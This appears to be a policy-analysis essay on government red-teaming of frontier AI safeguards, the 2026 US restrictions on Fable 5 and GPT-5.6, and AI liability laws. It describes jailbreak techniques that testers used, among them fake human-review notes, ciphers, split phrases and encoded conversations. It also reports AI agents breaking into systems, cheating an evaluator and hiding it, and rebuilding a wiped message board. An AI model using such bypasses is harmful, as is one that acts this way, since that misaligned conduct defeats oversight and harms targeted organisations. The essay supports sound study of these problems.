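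According to OpenAI, by the end of testing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the attacker was developing it. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing, but UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers.

OpenAI says that "some" of the reports led to each kind of fix but gives no numbers, so the share of UK AISI's findings it acted on is unknown. It also does not describe any advice it rejected. The work began in May, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and it included unreleased safeguards. At least some of the fixes were therefore probably made before release, which is what an advisory reviewer most wants.

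### What Anthropic fixed

Anthropic asked CAISI and UK AISI to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The testers tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before launch, and Anthropic says they found vulnerabilities before and after deployment.

Some of the weaknesses were simple. An attacker could get material past the classifier by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it, until Anthropic patched the flaw. Testers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and swapped characters, so Anthropic improved its detection of disguised text. It also adjusted its filters after testers broke a harmful phrase into pieces that looked harmless in a longer passage.

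Anthropic's response to one universal jailbreak went further. The testers had found a way to encode harmful conversations so that the usual detection missed them. Anthropic says it "fundamentally restructure[d]" its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, rather than only patching that method. Of the repairs either company describes, this comes closest to lasting change in practice, because a new design could protect later models against attacks nobody has tried yet. To confirm that, someone who knows the old attack would have to test those later models.

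Government testers kept finding ways past Anthropic's safeguards. They built an automated system that improves an attack step by step, and shortly before Anthropic published its account of the testing in September 2025, the system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published. The fixes probably made attacks harder, but an attacker with the testers' skill and access might still have succeeded.

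### How much credit the testers deserve

UK AISI and NIST both publicly endorsed the companies' accounts, but neither published its own. UK AISI said that the companies had given it the in-depth access it needed, and referred readers to their posts for details. NIST also cited the posts, and described "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". The judgement that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger also comes from OpenAI, which attributes it to UK AISI.

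This is weaker evidence than two independent descriptions of the same flaw and repair. Still, the testers could have objected to a false account, and OpenAI had little to gain by inventing an attack on its own product that worked half the time. The main risk is selective reporting, because both companies were writing to show that voluntary collaboration works and had little reason to mention any warning they had ignored.

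The evidence that government testers found flaws the companies would have missed is stronger in some cases than in others. The ChatGPT Agent attack is good evidence that CAISI added something, because OpenAI had tested the product itself and still released it with the flaws. UK AISI's contribution to stronger biological safeguards is harder to isolate. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns and worked with several other outside groups, so some of the improvement would probably have come without UK AISI. Anthropic also pays members of the public who report flaws. It says these programmes produce many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge.

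None of these accounts measures harm. Stronger safeguards should make misuse less likely, at least by people who would not switch to another model. But the repairs dealt mainly with people misusing a model or attacking its users, while in the most serious incidents of 2026 the models themselves gained unauthorised access to computer systems. OpenAI had been in the American programme for almost two years when its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and it planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

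The government's own testing has also caused trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), and AISI changed its evaluation protocols as a result, which was the clearest documented change in that case.

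### Gaps in who takes part

The 2024 and 2026 announcements together name five American developers, not including Meta. Developers have reasons to hesitate. Congressional Research Service analysts note that a company joining the framework under Trump's order may face more probing questions about its model's design and training data, and that federal systems holding such details could become a target for attackers. But a developer may be more willing to volunteer, partly for fear of an order against it, now that the government has restricted access to two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

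CAISI also tests models whose developers have made no agreement with it. In 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both Chinese models with published weights, and it assessed a third, Kimi K3, with UK AISI. The 2026 model assessments that NIST lists among CAISI's publications are of Chinese models. These reports can inform American buyers and officials, but developers can do little to fix copies that people have already downloaded. The public can therefore read about the models that testing is least able to change, but learns much less about the American models tested before launch.

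Governments can also stop willing developers from sharing models with willing testers. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report, whose sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared. According to the article, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

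If the reports are right, UK AISI lost the chance to advise on those models before their public release. That loss could be considerable, because UK AISI's work on prototypes over several months led to the longest documented series of repairs at OpenAI. American testers could do the same work with enough staff and time, but the order gives them no more than 30 days.

### The September 2026 commitment

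A week after those launches, on 29 September, Trump signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The CAISI announcements had not covered Meta. The companies promised "robust internal controls", including monitoring of what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. Each would also work with an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls were working, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

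Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. The text does not rule out making the steps law later, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

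The commitment differs from government testing in who receives the findings. CAISI and UK AISI testers report to the developer but also inform a government, which may have other powers. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board. That could work better than a tester's advice if the directors are willing to overrule the executives, since a board can delay a launch and CAISI cannot. It would achieve little if the committee received the reports without acting on them.

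Leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic publishes its own account of how it meets its commitments, which lists testing by UK AISI, CAISI and METR. This shows that Anthropic took part, but a company's description of its own conduct is not enough to establish how well it kept a promise. An external auditor could determine that if it were free to report a failure.

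On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. Duball writes that executives called for faster testing in company emails seen by the newspaper, and that the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, staff who knew the systems well had already given OpenAI the kind of warning that an auditor or a government tester would give.

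## What happened when the US government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted frontier models from two companies within two weeks. It issued a binding order covering Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already on the market, and asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Both companies complied, but only Anthropic was legally required to.

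| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Before launch** | US government and UK AISI tested the safeguards | Officials saw the launch plans and the model's abilities |
| **Government action** | Binding licence requirement on 12 June, three days after launch | Request to limit the launch, reported on 25 June |
| **Developer's response** | Withdrew both models for everyone that night | Began a limited preview on 26 June |
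| **General release** | Fable 5 returned on 1 July | Set for 9 July |

### Three days on the market

In April, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came later, share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners.

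Fable 5 first went through advisory review. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also told the government several times when it planned to launch, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

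But on 9 June, the day of the launch, the head of UK AISI's red team wrote that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the team needed a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions, and two more days to make the attack work on some longer tasks. The dates suggest the testers had this result by launch day, but it is unclear how much of it Anthropic knew when it decided to go ahead.

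Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials on another matter, and that the officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

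Officials tried for hours on 12 June to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. Anthropic says that at 1pm they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5.21pm, and users had lost access by about 10pm.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not order a recall, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

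### How dangerous was the bypass?

The letter gave no reason for the restriction, but David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave one the next day. He said a trusted partner had got past the guardrails that separated Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic replied in the same article that officials had offered no details in their first call and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

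In July, Jeffrey Kessler gave the government's on-the-record account to a House committee. He runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He did not say what the evaluation had found. No other department had formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said none needed to.

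Anthropic responded by running the same test on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

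Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testing centre rated highly. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability.

The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic measured what Amazon's technique had produced, while officials worried about the capabilities that the filters were blocking. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic thought the model too risky to release without safeguards, so easily bypassed safeguards would make Fable risky too. UK AISI's partial jailbreak lends this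 argument some support. For the bypass that prompted the order, however, Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence, and it suggests that the immediate danger was small.

Officials may have had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic when it extended access to Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Sacks denied that the restrictions were linked to Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the government, including its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. If the National Security Agency would have secured the controls anyway, better filters might not have kept Fable on the market.

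### What Anthropic did to get the order lifted

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users.

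By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more.

The order therefore led Anthropic to withdraw the model and change the product, and the company's public objections make it unlikely that it would have withdrawn the model that night anyway. It is much less clear that the order improved safety. If weaker models can do what the filter now blocks, an attacker can use one of those. If officials were right to fear a broader bypass, a filter aimed at one technique does little to prevent it. The withdrawal also hurt defenders. According to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and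 companies had lost access overnight.

Anthropic's promises about later models may matter more than the filter. It offered the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with staff to work beside the testers. It said it would tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and set up a team to watch for reports of them around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

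Much of this is advisory review, now backed by a threat. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick, in his letter of 30 June, reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had shared models with government testers for almost two years, but it now risked losing its best products if it stopped cooperating.

### OpenAI's staggered launch

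Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit the first release to partners the government had approved. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

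The preview began two days later. OpenAI gave the government the names of proposed customers, and officials gave feedback on them. The company called the arrangement voluntary but made clear that it disliked it. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), it called the limited release a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

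CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that GPT-5.6 would launch publicly two days later, according to Axios' *Scoop*. That report doesn't mention CAISI finding any flaw or OpenAI changing the model, so the request's documented effect was to change who could use GPT-5.6 and when.

Even the length of the delay is uncertain. If general release went ahead on schedule, it came 13 days after the preview began. But OpenAI had said at the start of the preview that people would spend two more weeks testing the model for weaknesses before launch. If the company had planned that testing before the government's request, some or all of the wait might have happened anyway.

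### What a comparison of the two can show

In the Anthropic case, officials tried persuasion and then issued an order on the same day, about the same flaw. Hours of persuasion did not get the model withdrawn, but the order did in less than five hours. Politico also reported, according to Bove, that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. This is unusually direct evidence that a binding order can change what a developer does when a request does not.

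The episode shows less about how well advice works in general. By Anthropic's account, officials asked the company to remove a successful product within 90 minutes without explaining the threat. A reviewer with a detailed technical finding and a proposed repair might have done better, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Fixing the filter would also have cost Anthropic far less than withdrawing the model.

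When OpenAI agreed to the government's request, it had just watched the government force its closest rival's best model off the market, and it had every reason to wonder what would happen if it refused. Its case therefore doesn't show that a request is enough by itself. OpenAI said a limited release was the quickest way to a full one, which makes sense only if it expected trouble otherwise. Kessler made the threat explicit in July when, according to S&P Global, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

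OpenAI may have agreed for other reasons. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models, so a staged launch may already have been under discussion. Trump's executive order on voluntary testing, signed on 2 June, also came before the shutdown. And a company gives up less by holding back an unreleased model than by withdrawing one its customers already use. With only two companies and so many differences between them, it's impossible to tell how much the order against Anthropic contributed. It probably made refusal look riskier, but OpenAI might have agreed without it.

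Government testers had access to Anthropic's Fable for weeks before launch, but the government stopped it only three days after launch. The tests may have missed what worried officials, the findings may not have reached the people with the power to act, or those people may have seen no reason to act until Amazon called. Any of these would be a weakness in the review that a stronger recall power would not fix.

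### Licensing without published rules

Critics said the government had begun to license frontier models without a law or a published standard. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who later became a critic of it, told Roytburg and Nolan that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. With no published criteria, officials could favour one company over another, and the loser would have no appeal or other remedy.

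When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This appears to be right about OpenAI's legal position, since OpenAI received a request and the June executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, and an official had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. A developer with such a model could therefore hardly regard the process as optional.

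The order's legal basis was doubtful. Export controls cover the transfer of goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department treated access to a model over the internet as a transfer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had taken the opposite view of remotely used software in three earlier advisory opinions. Users of Fable never see its weights or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic releases the technology to them. The department could answer that rivals can train their own models on Fable's replies, but its rules do not usually treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release.

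An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic instead complied and negotiated, and got its models back in less than three weeks, sooner than most lawsuits are resolved. An order that would not survive in court can still change a company's behaviour if obeying it is less burdensome than fighting it.

Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing models on that ground would halt nearly all new launches. Without criteria, developers also cannot tell which flaws will bring an order, and they may call officials before each launch instead of fixing particular flaws. That would give the government more influence without necessarily making the public safer.

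Opposition crossed party lines. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained about policy made through private letters to single companies. A congressional letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said the action raised important questions for the whole American AI industry. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the request to OpenAI that the country was straying from Trump's pro-innovation strategy at its peril. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe launches, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

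### Delays the companies chose themselves

In the autumn, both companies held back models without any publicly known government order. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". No available evidence shows that a government test prompted the decision. The announcement came a day before OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House commitment on internal controls, so OpenAI had a political reason to look careful, whatever its testers had found.

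Anthropic's announcement on 30 November covered several delays, and news reports often confused them. The six weeks in the headlines refer to training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

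Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had found its misuse filters "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

In the statements quoted in these reports, Amodei does not credit government testing with any of this, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's actions as voluntary and unilateral. Outside advice may still have played some part. By November, Anthropic had embedded evaluators from METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, with access similar to employees', though Amodei does not say they recommended a delay.

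The June order could also have influenced Anthropic's decision to pause its releases in the autumn because of weak filters. The company had lost its best models for more than two weeks over a weak filter, and the government had kept the right to act again. Anthropic might have paused because it feared a second order, or simply because it thought its filters were too weak.

Other pressures were building at the same time. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the government to help create a way to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people in the industry saw earlier training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI as a direct result of the letter. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic and that more than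 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public.

The delay may also have done less harm than Amodei suggested. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster.

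Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that his essay calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept pace with their abilities. This power would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

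## What penalties can follow harm from a frontier model, and have they been used?

The US government used export controls, which Congress had written for other purposes, to force Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of powerful AI models, and a new EU directive on defective products is about to cover software. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court is publicly known to have imposed a penalty under any of them. Lawsuits by bereaved families have been followed by more visible changes to products, but those families sued over chatbots, not the catastrophic risks the new laws describe.

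### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including every frontier developer selling in Europe. All providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act describes the most advanced models as posing "systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

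The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's escalating powers to demand documents, then examine the model itself, and then call for changes to it.

Under that last power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk revealed by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during those talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

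The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine only if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld information, refused access to its model or failed to carry out a requested measure. The Commission must show the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can fine a provider whose model has hurt no one, but harm alone is not enough for a fine, because a model can cause damage even if its provider properly assessed and reduced the risks.

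In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendment to either article, so the Commission's power to seek a recall and the size of its fines did not change. The package added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

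### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500m. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

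All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1m per violation for a missing or inadequate document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

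SB 53 has no penalty for harm itself. If a model carried out a cyberattack that caused $2bn of damage, its developer would owe nothing under SB 53 as long as it had published everything required, followed its framework and reported the attack on time. A developer whose model hurt nobody could owe up to $1m for failing to publish its framework. Other laws still apply, so victims of the attack could sue the first developer under ordinary liability rules.

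New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses nearly the same definitions. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have enough information to reasonably believe one has happened. The maximum penalty is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns and runs them before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and help pay for the office that supervises them. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

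New York's law was stricter before lawmakers amended it. The bill they passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the law that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed this ban. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

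Illinois's SB 315, signed on 7 July 2026, has the same maximum penalties as New York's law. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs, describe any serious departures from the law and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

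This requires developers to get an outside review but not to follow its advice. The penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, covers a developer that fails to have the audit done, but not one that rejects the auditor's recommendations. Still, a published report that a company had broken its own framework would give the attorney general most of what is needed to bring a case. The auditor checks compliance with the law, and might never test a model the way UK AISI or CAISI does.

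| Rule | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Breach of duties, refusal of access, ignoring a requested measure | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher; recall |
| **California SB 53** | Missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breach of own framework | State attorney general | $1m per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** | As in California, plus failure to file a disclosure statement | State attorney general; state office for filings | $1m, then $3m; $1,000 a day for not filing |
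| **Illinois SB 315** | As in New York, plus failure to hold an audit | State attorney general; state agency for filings | $1m, then $3m; daily penalty for not filing |
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Injury or loss caused by a defective product | Injured people, in national courts | No cap on damages |

None of the three states' frontier laws lets officials order a recall. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This focus may be a sensible first step, since regulators need to understand the models before they can set good standards for them, but it makes the laws better at producing information than at deterring harm.

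### Fines and revenue

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20bn in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1m in about 26 minutes and $3m in about 79 minutes. Even for a company with $500m in annual revenue, the smallest that these penalties can reach, $1m is 0.2% of a year's sales.

In the earlier example of a safety measure that costs $40m, a developer certain to pay a $1m penalty for skipping it would still save $39m. The state would have to prove 40 separate violations, each penalized at the maximum, before the penalties matched the cost, and the California law does not explain how to count violations. Even New York's original $30m maximum for a single violation would have been less than the cost of the measure.

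The European fine is much larger. For a company with $20bn in turnover, the maximum of 3% is $600m, so a chance of about 7% of paying it would justify the $40m. The developer would have to think the Commission was reasonably likely to find the breach, prove negligence and impose a severe fine, and the Commission has not yet done any of these to the provider of a general-purpose model. For many developers, a recall from the European market would probably cost more than the fine.

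Even a small penalty can affect a company, because a public finding that it lied about safety could put off customers, help injured people in other lawsuits and annoy the officials who decide whether to restrict its next model. Reporting rules also cost little to follow, so a modest fine may be enough to enforce them, but such a fine is much less likely to make a developer delay a launch.

### Damages for defective software

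The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product. An injured person can claim damages without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them.

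That could be very hard with an AI model, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. Breaking a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm also creates a presumption of defect, and such rules may include parts of the AI Act. In Shavell's terms, these provisions raise the chance that a firm pays for the harm it causes.

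The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. Companies cannot claim under it. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to claim under another law, but a patient physically injured as a result might have a claim under the directive. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it could exclude some models with published weights.

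Under the directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after it sold the product, unless the cause was a software update under its control or its failure to supply a needed security update. A developer that learns of a jailbreak after release and does nothing may therefore be unable to argue that the model was safe at launch. No court has tested the directive's new rules on a frontier model, because they have not yet started to apply.

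### What regulators have done so far

The European Commission has not announced any fine, withdrawal or recall involving a general-purpose model since its enforcement powers began. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and says the AI Office will use its formal powers if those talks fall short. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that the AI Act lets them use to show compliance.

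These private talks resemble the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, where regulators try persuasion before penalties. Four months of silence could mean that developers are fixing problems during the talks, or that the Commission is reluctant to act. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the talks are private.

Europe has used other laws more openly. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X over its Grok chatbot under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the site. Earlier that month, X had already limited image generation to paying users and announced blocks on undressing real people in pictures, so the investigation cannot have prompted those first changes, though public anger and the threat of official action may have. Data-protection authorities have also acted against AI companies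 under the GDPR.

In the United States, the first well-known complaint under SB 53 was about a model's release rather than an accident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by launching the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. The framework requires extra safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research when the model poses a high cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category (Fortune, 2026).

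OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods. California has announced no penalty over the release.

The dispute points to a weakness in holding companies to their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", which makes it hard to show that they broke a promise. Some commitments also became weaker in later versions.

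A framework with few firm promises is hard to breach, so SB 53 could reward a company for promising less. Companies must publish and justify each change, which discourages this a little. New York's law goes slightly further by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California's requires them to describe how they approach it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

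The mid-2026 incidents were the first serious test of these laws. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the message board they used to communicate, but the agents built a new board within days. In an early August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt, involving more than 17,000 actions, to steal the answers to a safety test.

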